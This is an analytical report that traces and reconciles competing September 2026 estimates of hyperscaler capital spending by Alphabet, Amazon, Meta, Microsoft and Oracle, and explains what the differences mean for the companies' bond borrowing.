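# Comparing the September 2026 estimates of hyperscaler capital spending in 2026 and 2027

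## What hyperscaler capital spending is and why it reached the bond market

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale. The term usually refers to five American companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft, and Oracle, a business-software company now building computing capacity for OpenAI. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is the money they spend on assets that last for years, and most of it now goes into data centers for artificial intelligence. In September 2026, the group was selling record amounts of bonds to pay for this construction. Estimates at the time put its 2026 capex between just under $700 billion and about $800 billion, and one forecast for 2027 reached $1.2 trillion.

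These estimates can differ because forecasters disagree about how much the companies will spend. They can also differ because one forecaster counted four companies and another five, because only one included leases, or because one made its estimate in June and the other in September. Lenders to these companies have good reason to separate real disagreement from differences in method and timing.

### What the money buys

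*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) puts a single data center site at 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt of electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly what a nuclear reactor produces. A company has to pay for land, buildings, cooling, a grid connection and sometimes a power station before it installs any servers, chips or networking gear. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, uses the rule of thumb that the structure takes about a quarter of the spending on a new data center and the equipment inside takes the rest.

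Processors and servers will take about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022, according to the financial-data company FactSet (2026). That is about $380 billion, roughly double the 2025 amount. Part of the increase comes from higher prices for memory chips, which are scarce, so a company that doubles its spending on servers does not get twice the computing power.

Chips also age faster than buildings. The companies currently assume that processors stay useful for five or six years, while the buildings last ten or more. As chips take a larger share of capex, more of it becomes replacement spending, and FactSet concludes that this makes the plans harder to wind down. Lenders who expect capex to fall once construction ends may therefore be wrong.

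### Forecasts, cash flow and bonds

Guidance is a company's own public forecast of its spending or results. Alphabet, for example, first said it would spend $175–185 billion in 2026, then raised the range to $180–190 billion when it reported first-quarter results. A consensus estimate is the average of outside analysts' published forecasts. At the end of July 2026, the consensus estimate compiled by Bloomberg for the five companies' 2026 capex was $777 billion.

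Operating cash flow is the cash a business produces from its operations before it pays for capital spending. Free cash flow is what remains afterwards. If a company has $100 billion of operating cash flow in a year and spends $60 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is $40 billion, which it can use to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt, or keep in the bank.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower usually pays a fixed rate of interest and repays the principal on a set date. BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026) reports that Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds in February 2026. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price paid. Its spread is the extra yield over a government bond of similar length, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Straits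 Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that Meta was offering more than 7% in early October, when ten-year US government bonds yielded a little over 5.3%. If Meta's bond also ran for ten years, its spread was around 170 basis points.

### What the companies spent from 2020 to 2025

Baynes (2026), in *Economics and markets*, a commentary for the fund manager Vanguard, used Bloomberg data to calculate the total actual capital spending of five hyperscalers. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* printed the annual totals alongside the companies' US bond sales.

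| Year | Capex, five companies | Change on the year | US bonds sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | $50 billion |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | $42 billion |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | $48 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | $17 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | $20 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | $93 billion |

Capex more than quadrupled in five years, with most of the rise in the last two. Borrowing rose later. In 2024 the companies added $87 billion to their annual capex but sold only $20 billion of bonds, less than half of what they sold in 2020, when they were spending far less. They paid for the first stage of the AI boom with their own cash. In 2025 they added another $175 billion to annual capex, and bond sales rose more than fourfold.

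Two counts of the same five companies' bond sales in 2025 differ in size but show the same jump. Gerut (2026), in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*, puts the total at about $121 billion, compared with Vanguard's $93 billion. Vanguard counts only US issuance, which may explain some of the difference, since several of the companies also borrow in euros, pounds and other currencies.

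### Why companies with so much cash began to borrow

Spending grew faster than operating cash flow. The company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $60 billion of capex, for example, has free cash flow of $40 billion. If its operating cash flow rises by a fifth, to $120 billion, while its capex rises to $130 billion, its free cash flow falls to minus $10 billion even though the underlying business is doing better. The company then has to cover the $10 billion shortfall with savings, new shares or debt.

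Something similar has happened to most of the group. FactSet found that free cash flow had fallen at most of the five since fiscal 2024, and in July it expected free cash flow for fiscal 2026 to be near zero or negative at all of them except Alphabet and Microsoft. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, a London equity-research firm, told a conference in September that capex would absorb nearly all of the four largest companies' operating cash flow in 2026. His dollar amounts are harder to use because they don't match the Bloomberg consensus. Saxena reports that he put capital investment at $1.8 trillion through 2028, some $600 billion more than the businesses will generate. The Bloomberg consensus for five companies totals about $3 trillion for 2026 to 2028, and Oracle's spending is much too small to explain the difference.

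As free cash flow shrank, the five companies funded more of their capex with debt. Their new debt equaled 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 and, by FactSet's count, 32% over the twelve months to mid-2026, by which time their total debt had reached about $700 billion. Roughly two thirds of the spending still came from other sources, chiefly the companies' own operations.

Savings would not have covered the spending for long. Alphabet ended 2025 with $126.8 billion of cash, well short of one year's capex at its 2026 guidance. Borrowing also has advantages for a company with a high credit rating. Baynes points out that long bonds spread the cost over the years in which the investment should pay off, leave the company's cash intact and cost less than issuing shares. Spreading the cost over many years makes more sense for a building than for a processor that the company expects to replace in six years.

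Aldasoro and colleagues thought in January that selling shares might be neither timely nor cheap, because AI share prices were volatile and new stock dilutes existing owners. By June, Alphabet had nevertheless sold shares in an $84.75 billion deal. That month Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) put the five companies' combined fundraising from bonds and shares at $255 billion. In another arrangement, the companies sign long leases on data centers that a separate vehicle borrows to build, which keeps much of the debt off their own books. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing", but identifies the corporate bond market as the hyperscalers' main source of finance.

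The five companies have not used the bond market equally. Microsoft had sold no bonds in 2026 up to June 26, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026). It relies more than the others on finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases paid for over time. At the other extreme, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB-, the lowest step of investment grade (the upper range of ratings, which many bond funds require), citing surging capex and negative free cash flow. A total for "the hyperscalers" therefore combines companies that another $10 billion of spending would affect very differently.

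### Three estimates and why a lender cares

Three estimates of hyperscaler capital spending were circulating in September 2026. One covered five companies, and its 2027 figure matches a forecast by Goldman Sachs strategists that the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported in *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). The others came from the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the bank JPMorgan.

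| Estimate | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-company estimate | Five | About $800 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| NDTV | Four | $720–760 billion | |
| JPMorgan | Hyperscalers as a group | $697 billion | |

The lowest and highest estimates for 2026 are about $100 billion apart, which is more than all the bonds the five companies sold in the United States in 2025. If the companies actually spent the difference, they would raise a good part of it by selling new bonds, because free cash flow is near zero at several of them. In July, Ma (2026) made this connection in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, writing that more bonds were on the way because Amazon had raised its capex guidance.

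A company's existing bonds lose value when it has to offer higher interest on new ones. Suppose an investor paid 100 for a ten-year bond with interest of 5% a year, and the same company soon afterwards has to offer 5.5% to sell its next batch. The price of the first bond falls to about 96, and a thirty-year bond on the same terms falls to about 93. Hyperscalers have sold a great deal of debt at thirty years and beyond, so their lenders are exposed to the larger loss. The investor still gets every payment on time, but the loss affects anyone who sells early or has to report the value of a portfolio each month.

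This is why lenders can worry about capex without expecting anyone to go bankrupt. The portfolio managers in BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) were concerned about the volume and unpredictability of borrowing rather than default, and some were rethinking how much of one borrower's debt they should hold. Hindustan Times' *The Quarter-Trillion-Dollar Onslaught of AI Bonds Is Testing Investors’ Limits* (2026) had already linked weaker bond prices in July to borrowing that exceeded expectations. Bondholders sued Oracle in January 2026, saying that they had lost money because the company had not disclosed how much more debt it would need to sell.

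Expected borrowing can move bond prices before it happens. Early in the year, Alphabet and Meta had to pay 10 to 15 basis points more on new bonds than on their existing ones, a gap called a new-issue concession. Analysts at the fund manager Janus Henderson, whom Gerut quotes, attributed this partly to the debt investors expected in 2026 and 2027. The amount is small, but the companies are among the strongest borrowers in the world. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, argued in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that a company expecting AI to return 30% or more may not care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points, so a buyer who likes today's price may get a better one by waiting. How long to wait depends on how much more the companies will spend.

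Comparing the estimates takes six steps, and the order matters, because each one removes a difference that would otherwise distort the next.

1. Find the source of each figure: who first published it, and whether it rests on company guidance, on a consensus or on one bank's own forecast.
2. Match the companies, since a total for four of them cannot stand beside a total for five until someone adds or removes the fifth.
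3. Match the kind of spending and the twelve months. Some totals include finance leases, and a company's fiscal year need not be the calendar year; Oracle's ends in May.
4. Allow for the date. Companies raised their guidance more than once during 2026, so an older estimate may be lower merely because it is older.
5. Judge the forecast for 2027, where there are no results to check it against.
6. Work out what any remaining difference means for borrowing.

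## Tracing the September figures to their sources

Of the three September estimates, only NDTV's range of $720–760 billion has no identifiable author. The five-company figures come from a note that Goldman Sachs sent to clients in late September, and the $697 billion estimate comes from an article that JPMorgan had put online by 10 August.

Knowing who produced a figure helps mainly because it shows whether the figure is a bank's own forecast, a consensus, or a sum of the companies' guidance. A bank's own forecast is the opinion of one team. The three are also updated at different speeds. When Amazon raises its guidance, the sum changes the same day, and the consensus follows over the next week or two as analysts redo their spreadsheets. A forecast in an article on a bank's website can stay the same for months.

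### Goldman's $800 billion and $1.2 trillion

On the evening of 25 September, Sina Finance (2026) ran a four-sentence item on its Chinese newswire about a Goldman Sachs forecast. Goldman expected the five largest American hyperscalers to raise AI infrastructure spending by 54% in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, which was more than Wall Street expected. Sina Finance named the five as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, and put their 2026 spending at $800 billion. About forty minutes later, Jiemian's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) named the analyst, Ryan Hammond, and reported that the market as a whole expected $1.1 trillion for 2027.

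These reports do not make clear whose estimate the $800 billion is. Both outlets use a Chinese verb for "expect" that needs no subject, so the sentence can mean that Hammond expects $800 billion or that analysts in general do.

The figure is probably a consensus. On its website, Goldman Sachs attributes a 2026 total of about $800 billion to "the consensus of analyst estimates". Hammond's team had apparently used existing estimates as a baseline before. In an article published by Goldman Sachs in December 2025, the team argued that 2026 spending could exceed the estimates at the time by as much as $200 billion.

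Another Goldman note from the same period allows a rough cross-check. Zhao's *高盛测算："AI第二阶段"的"资本缺口"要怎么补？* reports that Eric Sheridan, who leads the bank's internet and technology team, quoted a consensus of $1.89 trillion for the same five companies over 2026 and 2027 together. Subtracting Jiemian's $1.1 trillion for 2027 leaves $790 billion for 2026, though this could be $50 billion too high or too low because the $1.1 trillion is rounded. The result is close to the $794 billion that AskFuzz, an automated summary of a report by the Indian news agency ANI, gives as the standard projection for American hyperscalers. Because that summary is machine-written, its figure is only a lead to check.

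If the $800 billion is a consensus, only the $1.2 trillion is Goldman's own forecast, and the 54% growth rate compares Goldman's forecast for 2027 with other forecasters' estimate for 2026. If Goldman privately expected $850 billion for 2026, for example, the growth it expected would be about 45%, and readers of the news reports could not tell.

Aviva Investors had already published the $800 billion figure in July, before Hammond's note, as the total of the five companies' own guidance for calendar 2026. A September reference to "$800 billion" could therefore have come from the summer guidance or from an average of analysts' forecasts, which happened to agree. The total has risen only a little since. At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the five companies' planned spending at up to $828 billion.

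The reports also describe the spending differently. Sina Finance wrote of AI infrastructure, while Jiemian wrote of capital expenditure. Capital expenditure is the better description of the $800 billion, since Goldman warns on its website that not all hyperscaler capex is necessarily related to AI. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs Research has separately estimated AI investment alone at $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. His estimate includes private companies and companies outside the United States, so it is larger than the hyperscaler total even though it counts a narrower kind of spending. Readers could easily mistake the $1 trillion for a cautious Goldman forecast of hyperscaler capex in 2027.

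Sheridan's note is just as easy to misuse. Subtracting $800 billion for 2026 from its $1.73 trillion total for 2026 and 2027 does not give a valid estimate of 2027 capex. The result, $930 billion, is far below Hammond's $1.2 trillion. Zhao breaks the total down into six companies: Alphabet ($470 billion), Amazon ($424 billion), Microsoft ($327 billion), Meta ($309 billion), Oracle ($165 billion) and SpaceX ($31 billion). Without SpaceX, the usual five come to about $1.7 trillion, nearly $200 billion less than the consensus that Sheridan quotes for the same companies and years. Yet Zhang, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, reports from the same note that Goldman's forecast for 2027 is above the consensus. The most likely explanation is that the $1.73 trillion leaves out part of the companies' capex, since Zhao and Zhang both describe it as spending on AI computing.

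### Three totals from JPMorgan

The $697 billion figure appears in an article on J.P. Morgan's website about how companies finance data centers. The bank gives it as its estimate of 2026 capex for "the five largest U.S. hyperscalers" and adds that the total has risen by $173 billion since the beginning of the year. Unlike the $800 billion figure, which is probably an average, this is a single bank's estimate.

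J.P. Morgan does not name the five companies. In a copy of the article from 10 August, it wrote only of "hyperscalers", without saying how many. The count of five and the $173 billion appear in a copy from 21 August. The bank published no breakdown by company, so it is unconfirmed whether its five are the same as Goldman's.

J.P. Morgan's article is undated, but it describes a bond sale of June 2026 and was online by 10 August, so it must date from between June and 10 August. CoStar News' *Data center capital investment projected to reach nearly $700 billion this year* (2026), also from 10 August, refers to a new JPMorgan report, probably the same one. The estimate that people were quoting in September was thus at least several weeks old, and it may date from before Amazon raised its guidance in July.

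CoStar also changed the description of the estimate. J.P. Morgan had estimated the capex of a group of American companies, but CoStar reported that technology firms "and their financial partners" would put nearly $700 billion into data center networks in the United States. CoStar's figure is roughly right, but its definition is wrong, because the companies also build abroad and their partners' money is not part of their capex.

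JPMorgan put out two other totals for 2026 that summer. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 June that the bank expected capex of $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. Gupta and Roberts (2026) gave nearly $791 billion for 2026 in *AI's next act doesn't have to choose*, a market commentary that J.P. Morgan Private Bank published on 7 August.

That is $94 billion more than the $697 billion, and both numbers were on JPMorgan websites in the same week of August. The gap is almost as large as the one between the lowest and highest September estimates. Gupta and Roberts took their number from Bloomberg data and did not present it as a JPMorgan forecast, so the gap does not show that two departments of the bank disagreed. But a journalist could have attributed any of the three totals to JPMorgan without misquoting anyone. Readers therefore need the date and the department, as well as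 the bank's name, to identify an estimate.

### NDTV's range

NDTV's range circulated as a total for four companies, with a growth rate of 77% over 2025. It is unknown who calculated the total, when, or which four companies it covers.

Whether an estimate is a single figure or a range is some evidence of where it came from. Analysts normally publish one figure per company, while companies often give a range. If one company plans to spend $100–110 billion and another $150–160 billion, their combined range is $250–270 billion. A range for a whole group is therefore often the sum of the companies' own guidance, although it can also be the spread between a cautious analyst's estimate and an optimistic one's.

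*Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the combined forecasts of Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon at $720–740 billion at the end of October. A few days later, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gave more than $720 billion for the same companies. The lower end of NDTV's range matches these totals.

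The upper end, NDTV's $760 billion, is harder to trace. It is $20 billion above the most that the four companies in the EconoTimes count were planning to spend by late October. Companies tend to narrow their ranges during the year, so a total calculated in September could have been higher. Meta's October update doesn't support this explanation, however, because it raised the bottom of the company's range by $5 billion and left the top unchanged. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a total of $745 billion for 2026 at the end of July, which is still $15 billion below NDTV's figure.

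None of this establishes which companies NDTV counted. The range offers loose support for other four-company totals, but it is a poor basis for further calculations. For instance, subtracting it from Goldman's $800 billion leaves $40–80 billion, which would be an estimate of Oracle's capex only if both totals used the same definition and date and Oracle were the missing company.

### The Bloomberg consensus of 31 July

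The best-documented total comes from Bloomberg via Vanguard. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Chief Investment Officer printed the more exact 2027 figure of $1.08 trillion, named the five companies included (the same five as in Hammond's note), and dated the data to 31 July. These details let readers compare the total with others and see what needs adjusting.

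Even so, readers can misinterpret Vanguard's figures in two ways. First, they can think the figures are newer than they are. Vanguard published them on 19 August, and Chief Investment Officer reprinted them on 24 September, one day before the Chinese reports on Goldman's note. Anyone who read the reprint and those reports that week could have thought the figures equally recent, but the Bloomberg data were already eight weeks old. Second, readers can mistake the $777 billion for 2026 for actual spending, because Vanguard's written description of its chart lists it as such, in the same sentence as the results for 2020 to 2025. Five months of 2026 were still to come when Bloomberg's data were current. The notes to the reprinted chart correctly class everything from 2026 onward as consensus estimates.

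The figures also come from more than one consensus. The Bloomberg averages for 2026 and 2027 add up to about $1.86 trillion. Zhang notes that Sheridan's $1.89 trillion for the same companies and years comes from Visible Alpha, a data firm that collects analysts' models. The difference of about 2% could come from a different date or a slightly different set of analysts. Gupta and Roberts' $791 billion is also Bloomberg data, in a commentary that appeared one week after the date of Vanguard's $777 billion. The $777 billion, $791 billion and $800 billion may well be the same average of much the same forecasts, looked up on different days and rounded differently, so they should not count as three independent estimates.

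The consensus is also not fully independent of the banks. Stodden and Dignacco (2026), of the fund manager T. Rowe Price, describe Bloomberg's number as the mean of a survey of sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers. The survey presumably includes forecasts from Goldman and JPMorgan. A bank's estimate therefore gains little support from being close to the average, though one far from it does show that the bank disagrees with its competitors.

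| Estimate | Origin | Date | Companies | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion for 2026 | Goldman Sachs, Hammond's note | Reported 25 September | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Probably a consensus |
| $1.2 trillion for 2027 | Goldman Sachs, Hammond's note | Reported 25 September | The same five | The bank's forecast |
| $697 billion for 2026 | J.P. Morgan | Between June and 10 August | Five, unnamed | The bank's estimate |
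| $720–760 billion for 2026 | Unknown, carried by NDTV | Unknown | Four, unnamed | Unknown, possibly a sum of guidance |
| $777 billion for 2026, $1.08 trillion for 2027 | Bloomberg, published by Vanguard | 31 July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Consensus |

### Checking the arithmetic

Most news reports on capex give a total along with a growth rate or the size of a revision, so readers can quickly check one number against the other. If the two are inconsistent, someone has probably combined figures from different sources.

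Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2027 are consistent: adding 54% to $800 billion gives $1.23 trillion, which rounds to the reported $1.2 trillion. However, any 2026 total from about $750 billion to $810 billion would give the same rounded result, and Bloomberg's $777 billion comes closest, at $1.197 trillion. This calculation therefore cannot establish which 2026 total Hammond started from.

Goldman's 54% growth rate does rule out JPMorgan's $697 billion as the 2026 base for its $1.2 trillion estimate, because $697 billion would grow to only $1.07 trillion at that rate. The sentence "Hyperscalers will spend $697 billion this year and $1.2 trillion next year" takes each figure from a respectable source, but it combines two banks' estimates and implies growth of 72%. Goldman had 54%, and the Bloomberg consensus implies 39%. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from using JPMorgan's estimate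 for 2026 and Goldman's for 2027.

If JPMorgan raised its estimate by $173 billion to $697 billion, it must have expected about $524 billion at the start of the year. That is plausible, because Hammond's team wrote in December 2025 that $700 billion would be up to $200 billion more than the estimates of the time, which puts those estimates at roughly $500 billion. The $173 billion is a change in the forecast, not growth over 2025. The five companies in Vanguard's count spent $416 billion that year, over $100 billion less than $524 billion.

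JPMorgan's January estimate of $524 billion was level with other analysts' estimates or slightly above them. Stodden and Dignacco give a Bloomberg mean of just over $580 billion for early February. By 31 July the mean was $777 billion, $80 billion more than JPMorgan's new estimate. JPMorgan thus moved from near the average to well below it, perhaps because it became more cautious than its competitors. It may also have updated its estimate before they did, which is a real possibility because the date of the article is uncertain.

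NDTV's range does not match 77% growth in spending. The usual estimate of four companies' spending in 2025 is about $410 billion, and a 77% rise from there gives about $725 billion, near the bottom of the range. Reaching the midpoint of $740 billion would take a rise of 80%, and reaching the top, $760 billion, would take 85%. Rounding cannot explain the mismatch, because 77% growth would lead to $760 billion only from a base of $429 billion.

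The 77% growth rate may have been calculated for an earlier total of about $725 billion and kept after someone replaced that total with a range. Morales's $745 billion is 82% above $410 billion, so a writer who updated the total to that figure but kept the old percentage would have produced the same kind of mismatch. The growth rate may instead have been calculated from the wrong base. Growth of 77% from Vanguard's $416 billion for five companies gives $736 billion, close to the middle of NDTV's range, but that would mean dividing a four-company total by a five-company one. The figures are inconsistent, but the arithmetic alone does not establish which one is out of place.

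The two totals for 2025 are also inconsistent. If four companies spent $410 billion and five spent $416 billion, Oracle, the fifth, would have spent $6 billion. That is hardly credible when Sheridan's note assigns Oracle $165 billion of AI spending over the following two years. Both totals describe a year that is already over, so they must define capital spending differently.

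## Matching the companies

A third total, whose companies are known, makes it easier to compare Goldman's five-company total with NDTV's four-company one. The table below adds up the companies' own spending guidance as of the end of September 2026. The middle column shows the midpoint of each range.

| 2026 capex, $ billion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 195 | 200 | 205 |
| Amazon | 220 | 220 | 220 |
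| Meta | 130 | 137.5 | 145 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| **Four companies** | **720** | **732.5** | **745** |
| Oracle (estimate) | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| **Five companies** | **804** | **820.5** | **837** |

Amazon and Microsoft each gave a single figure, so each company's three values are the same. Oracle's values are estimates, because it gives guidance only for fiscal years ending in May.

### How the guidance reached these levels

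Alphabet raised its guidance twice, first because of an acquisition and then because it was building faster. Its initial range, $175–185 billion, was about twice the $91.4 billion that Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gives for 2025. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) explains that the April increase of $5 billion included investment related to Intersect, a data center and energy company that Alphabet had bought in March. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the second increase, to $195–205 billion, on 22 July. According to W.Media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026), Alphabet was speeding up delivery of computing capacity to meet demand.

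On 30 July, Amazon raised its spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the increase to higher memory costs. Amazon would therefore pay a tenth more for roughly the same equipment. Jassy also said that Amazon would still not have enough capacity to meet demand, so it might raise the forecast again.

Meta began the year with a range of $115–135 billion and raised it to $125–145 billion in April. FactSet links the rise in the whole group's guidance to component prices, especially for memory. In July, Meta (2026) narrowed the range to $130–145 billion, which raised the midpoint by $2.5 billion but left the maximum unchanged. Meta had ruled out the lowest outcomes, which is easier to do with half the year over.

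In April, Microsoft told investors it would spend $190 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026). In July it lowered the figure to about $175 billion. CFO Dive attributes the difference to an accounting change that spreads the cost of data centers and offices over a longer period, which moves some future leases out of capex. The assumed life of these buildings rose from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Fortune (2026) points out that the size of the investment stays the same.

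This change makes the summer's increase look smaller. Between the April and July results, the midpoint of the four companies' combined guidance rose by $22.5 billion. If Microsoft's figure had been $190 billion both times, the midpoint would have risen by $37.5 billion.

Oracle's spending is the hardest to forecast. In September 2025 it expected to spend $35 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, and in December it raised that to $50 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that Oracle had just spent about $12 billion in a quarter for which analysts had expected $8.25 billion. It spent $55.7 billion over the full year. Oracle forecast up to $95 billion for the fiscal year to May 2027 and expected customers to repay up to $25 billion of it, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). The Next Web gives the same forecast as roughly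 $70 billion net, with prepayments for components adding $20–25 billion, so the reported figure should be $90–95 billion.

Oracle's quarters end in February, May, August and November, so the closest match to calendar 2026 is the twelve months from December 2025 to November 2026. Subtracting the first two quarters of fiscal 2026 from that year's total leaves about $35 billion for December to May. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* gives $28.45 billion for June to August, bringing the nine-month total to about $64 billion. If Oracle spends $90 billion in fiscal 2027, with the remainder spread evenly over the last three quarters, it will spend about $20.5 billion from September to November. This gives the low value of $84 billion in the table. If it instead spends as much as it did from June to August, the total is $92 billion.

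Third-quarter results in October changed the four-company total only a little. Meta raised the bottom of its range again, to $135 billion. If the other three had kept their July figures, the total would have become $725–745 billion. EconoTimes counted $720–740 billion, so either one of the other three had trimmed its guidance by about $5 billion or EconoTimes rounded down.

### Where NDTV's range probably comes from

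The guidance also explains most of what was puzzling about NDTV's estimate. The four companies' combined range depends on whether it uses the April or July guidance and on which Microsoft figure it includes.

| Guidance used, $ billion | Sum of low ends | Sum of high ends |
|---|---|---|
| After April results | 695 | 725 |
| After July results, Microsoft at 175 | 720 | 745 |
| After July results, Microsoft at 190 | 735 | 760 |

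NDTV's $720 billion is the sum of the July low ends with Microsoft at $175 billion, and its $760 billion is the sum of the July high ends with Microsoft at $190 billion. Someone seems to have treated the two Microsoft figures as the ends of a range, although they describe the same plan under two accounting methods. The $745 billion that Morales reported on 31 July is the sum of the high ends with Microsoft at the new figure of $175 billion.

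NDTV's 77% growth rate also fits. It corresponds to a total of about $725 billion, the sum of the high ends of the April ranges, so whoever compiled the estimate probably updated the total after the July results but not the percentage.

With this many possible sums, one match could easily be luck, but three matches from the same four companies' guidance are much less likely to be. NDTV's four companies are therefore almost certainly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, although the matches don't show who added up the figures. Calculated consistently, the range would be $720–745 billion under Microsoft's new accounting or $735–760 billion under its old accounting. Both ranges are $25 billion wide, compared with $40 billion for NDTV's.

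### How much of the gap Oracle explains

Goldman's $800 billion estimate is $40–80 billion above NDTV's range and $60 billion above its midpoint, but only Goldman's includes Oracle. Oracle's estimated spending of $84–92 billion is larger than the whole gap. Adding the middle value of $88 billion to NDTV's $740 billion midpoint gives $828 billion for the same five companies, which is $28 billion more than Goldman's estimate.

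About $8 billion of that $28 billion comes from NDTV's mixture of Microsoft figures. Replacing its range with the consistent $720–745 billion lowers the five-company midpoint to about $820 billion. Most of the remaining $20 billion could depend on whether Oracle's spending includes equipment that its customers pay for in advance. Constellation Research reports that Oracle spent $17.97 billion of its own cash from June to August after subtracting these prepayments, over $10 billion less than the reported figure. Assuming there are no prepayments to subtract before June, this puts Oracle's spending at about $70 billion for the twelve months to November and the five-company midpoint at about $803 billion.

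This is close enough to Goldman's $800 billion to reconcile the two estimates, but Goldman may not have subtracted the prepayments. It could have reached the same total by, for example, counting Oracle in full and expecting slightly less from Amazon. The prepayments are still worth tracking because they are large. In its June results, Oracle put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its big AI contracts at $75 billion and said that this substantially reduces the capital it has to raise.

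A later total supports the estimate of about $88 billion for Oracle's reported spending. At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez put the five companies' plans at up to $828 billion. EconoTimes put the other four companies' plans at up to $740 billion, which leaves exactly $88 billion for Oracle. The exact match is accidental, since the two outlets may have used different definitions, but both were adding up company plans in the same few days.

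A less careful choice of Oracle figure would have changed the result. Oracle's fiscal 2026 had ended by September, and its $55.7 billion was the most recent full-year total. Using it would have put the five-company midpoint at $788 billion, $12 billion below Goldman's figure. Using the top of the fiscal 2027 guidance, $95 billion, would have put it at about $828 billion. These two midpoints differ by nearly $40 billion, more than the width of the four-company range, even though Oracle is the smallest of the five companies.

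JPMorgan's estimate of $697 billion for five companies is $23 billion below the low end of four companies' guidance, and the gap grows to $107 billion when the guidance also covers five. Swapping one company for another could not plausibly close a gap that large. A narrower definition of spending is a likelier explanation, perhaps together with an older date, since FactSet expected the five companies' cash capex to be just over $690 billion in fiscal 2026.

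### What a sum of guidance can and cannot tell a lender

Adding up the low ends and then the high ends gives a range wider than the likely range of outcomes. The four companies together spend $720 billion only if Alphabet and Meta both finish at the bottom of their ranges, and $745 billion only if both finish at the top. Usually a high result at one company will partly offset a low result at the other.

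Suppose that Amazon and Microsoft spend exactly what they announced, and that Alphabet and Meta are each equally likely to finish anywhere in their ranges, independently of each other. The total then has about an 83% chance of falling between $725 billion and $740 billion. It has only about an 8% chance of falling in the lowest $5 billion of its range, and the same chance of falling in the highest $5 billion. If more companies gave ranges, the total would be even more likely to fall near the middle.

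The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the results are independent. All of these companies buy memory, and most of them buy processors from the same few suppliers, so a price increase tends to raise everyone's spending at once, and a shortage can delay everyone's deliveries. Such shared causes can push the total outside the range, as they did in 2026. The high ends of the four companies' guidance added up to $725 billion in April, but by the end of July the low ends added up to $735 billion on the same accounting.

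Single figures make the range of the total too narrow. Amazon's $220 billion adds nothing to its width, even though Amazon had just changed that figure by $20 billion, more than the whole width of Meta's range. Adding up the ranges that other companies give makes the total too wide, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A forecast is someone's judgment of what will happen, while a sum of guidance adds up the companies' own plans, which they describe on different dates and which assume they can get the equipment. An analyst who thinks Alphabet will run out of electrical power, say, can forecast less than Alphabet's guidance, but a sum of guidance doesn't adjust for such doubts. It also doesn't account for possible conflicts between the companies' plans. If the five together plan to buy more chips than manufacturers can produce, some of them will have to wait or pay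 more.

Alphabet's results show how much can still change late in the year. It spent $35.7 billion in the first quarter and $44.9 billion in the second. To reach $195–205 billion for the year, it had to spend an average of $57–62 billion in each remaining quarter, 27–39% more than in the second. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, warned in February that the supply and price of components and the timing of payments could all affect reported capex. If Alphabet pays for a batch of servers in early January instead of late December, that spending moves from 2026 capex to 2027 capex.

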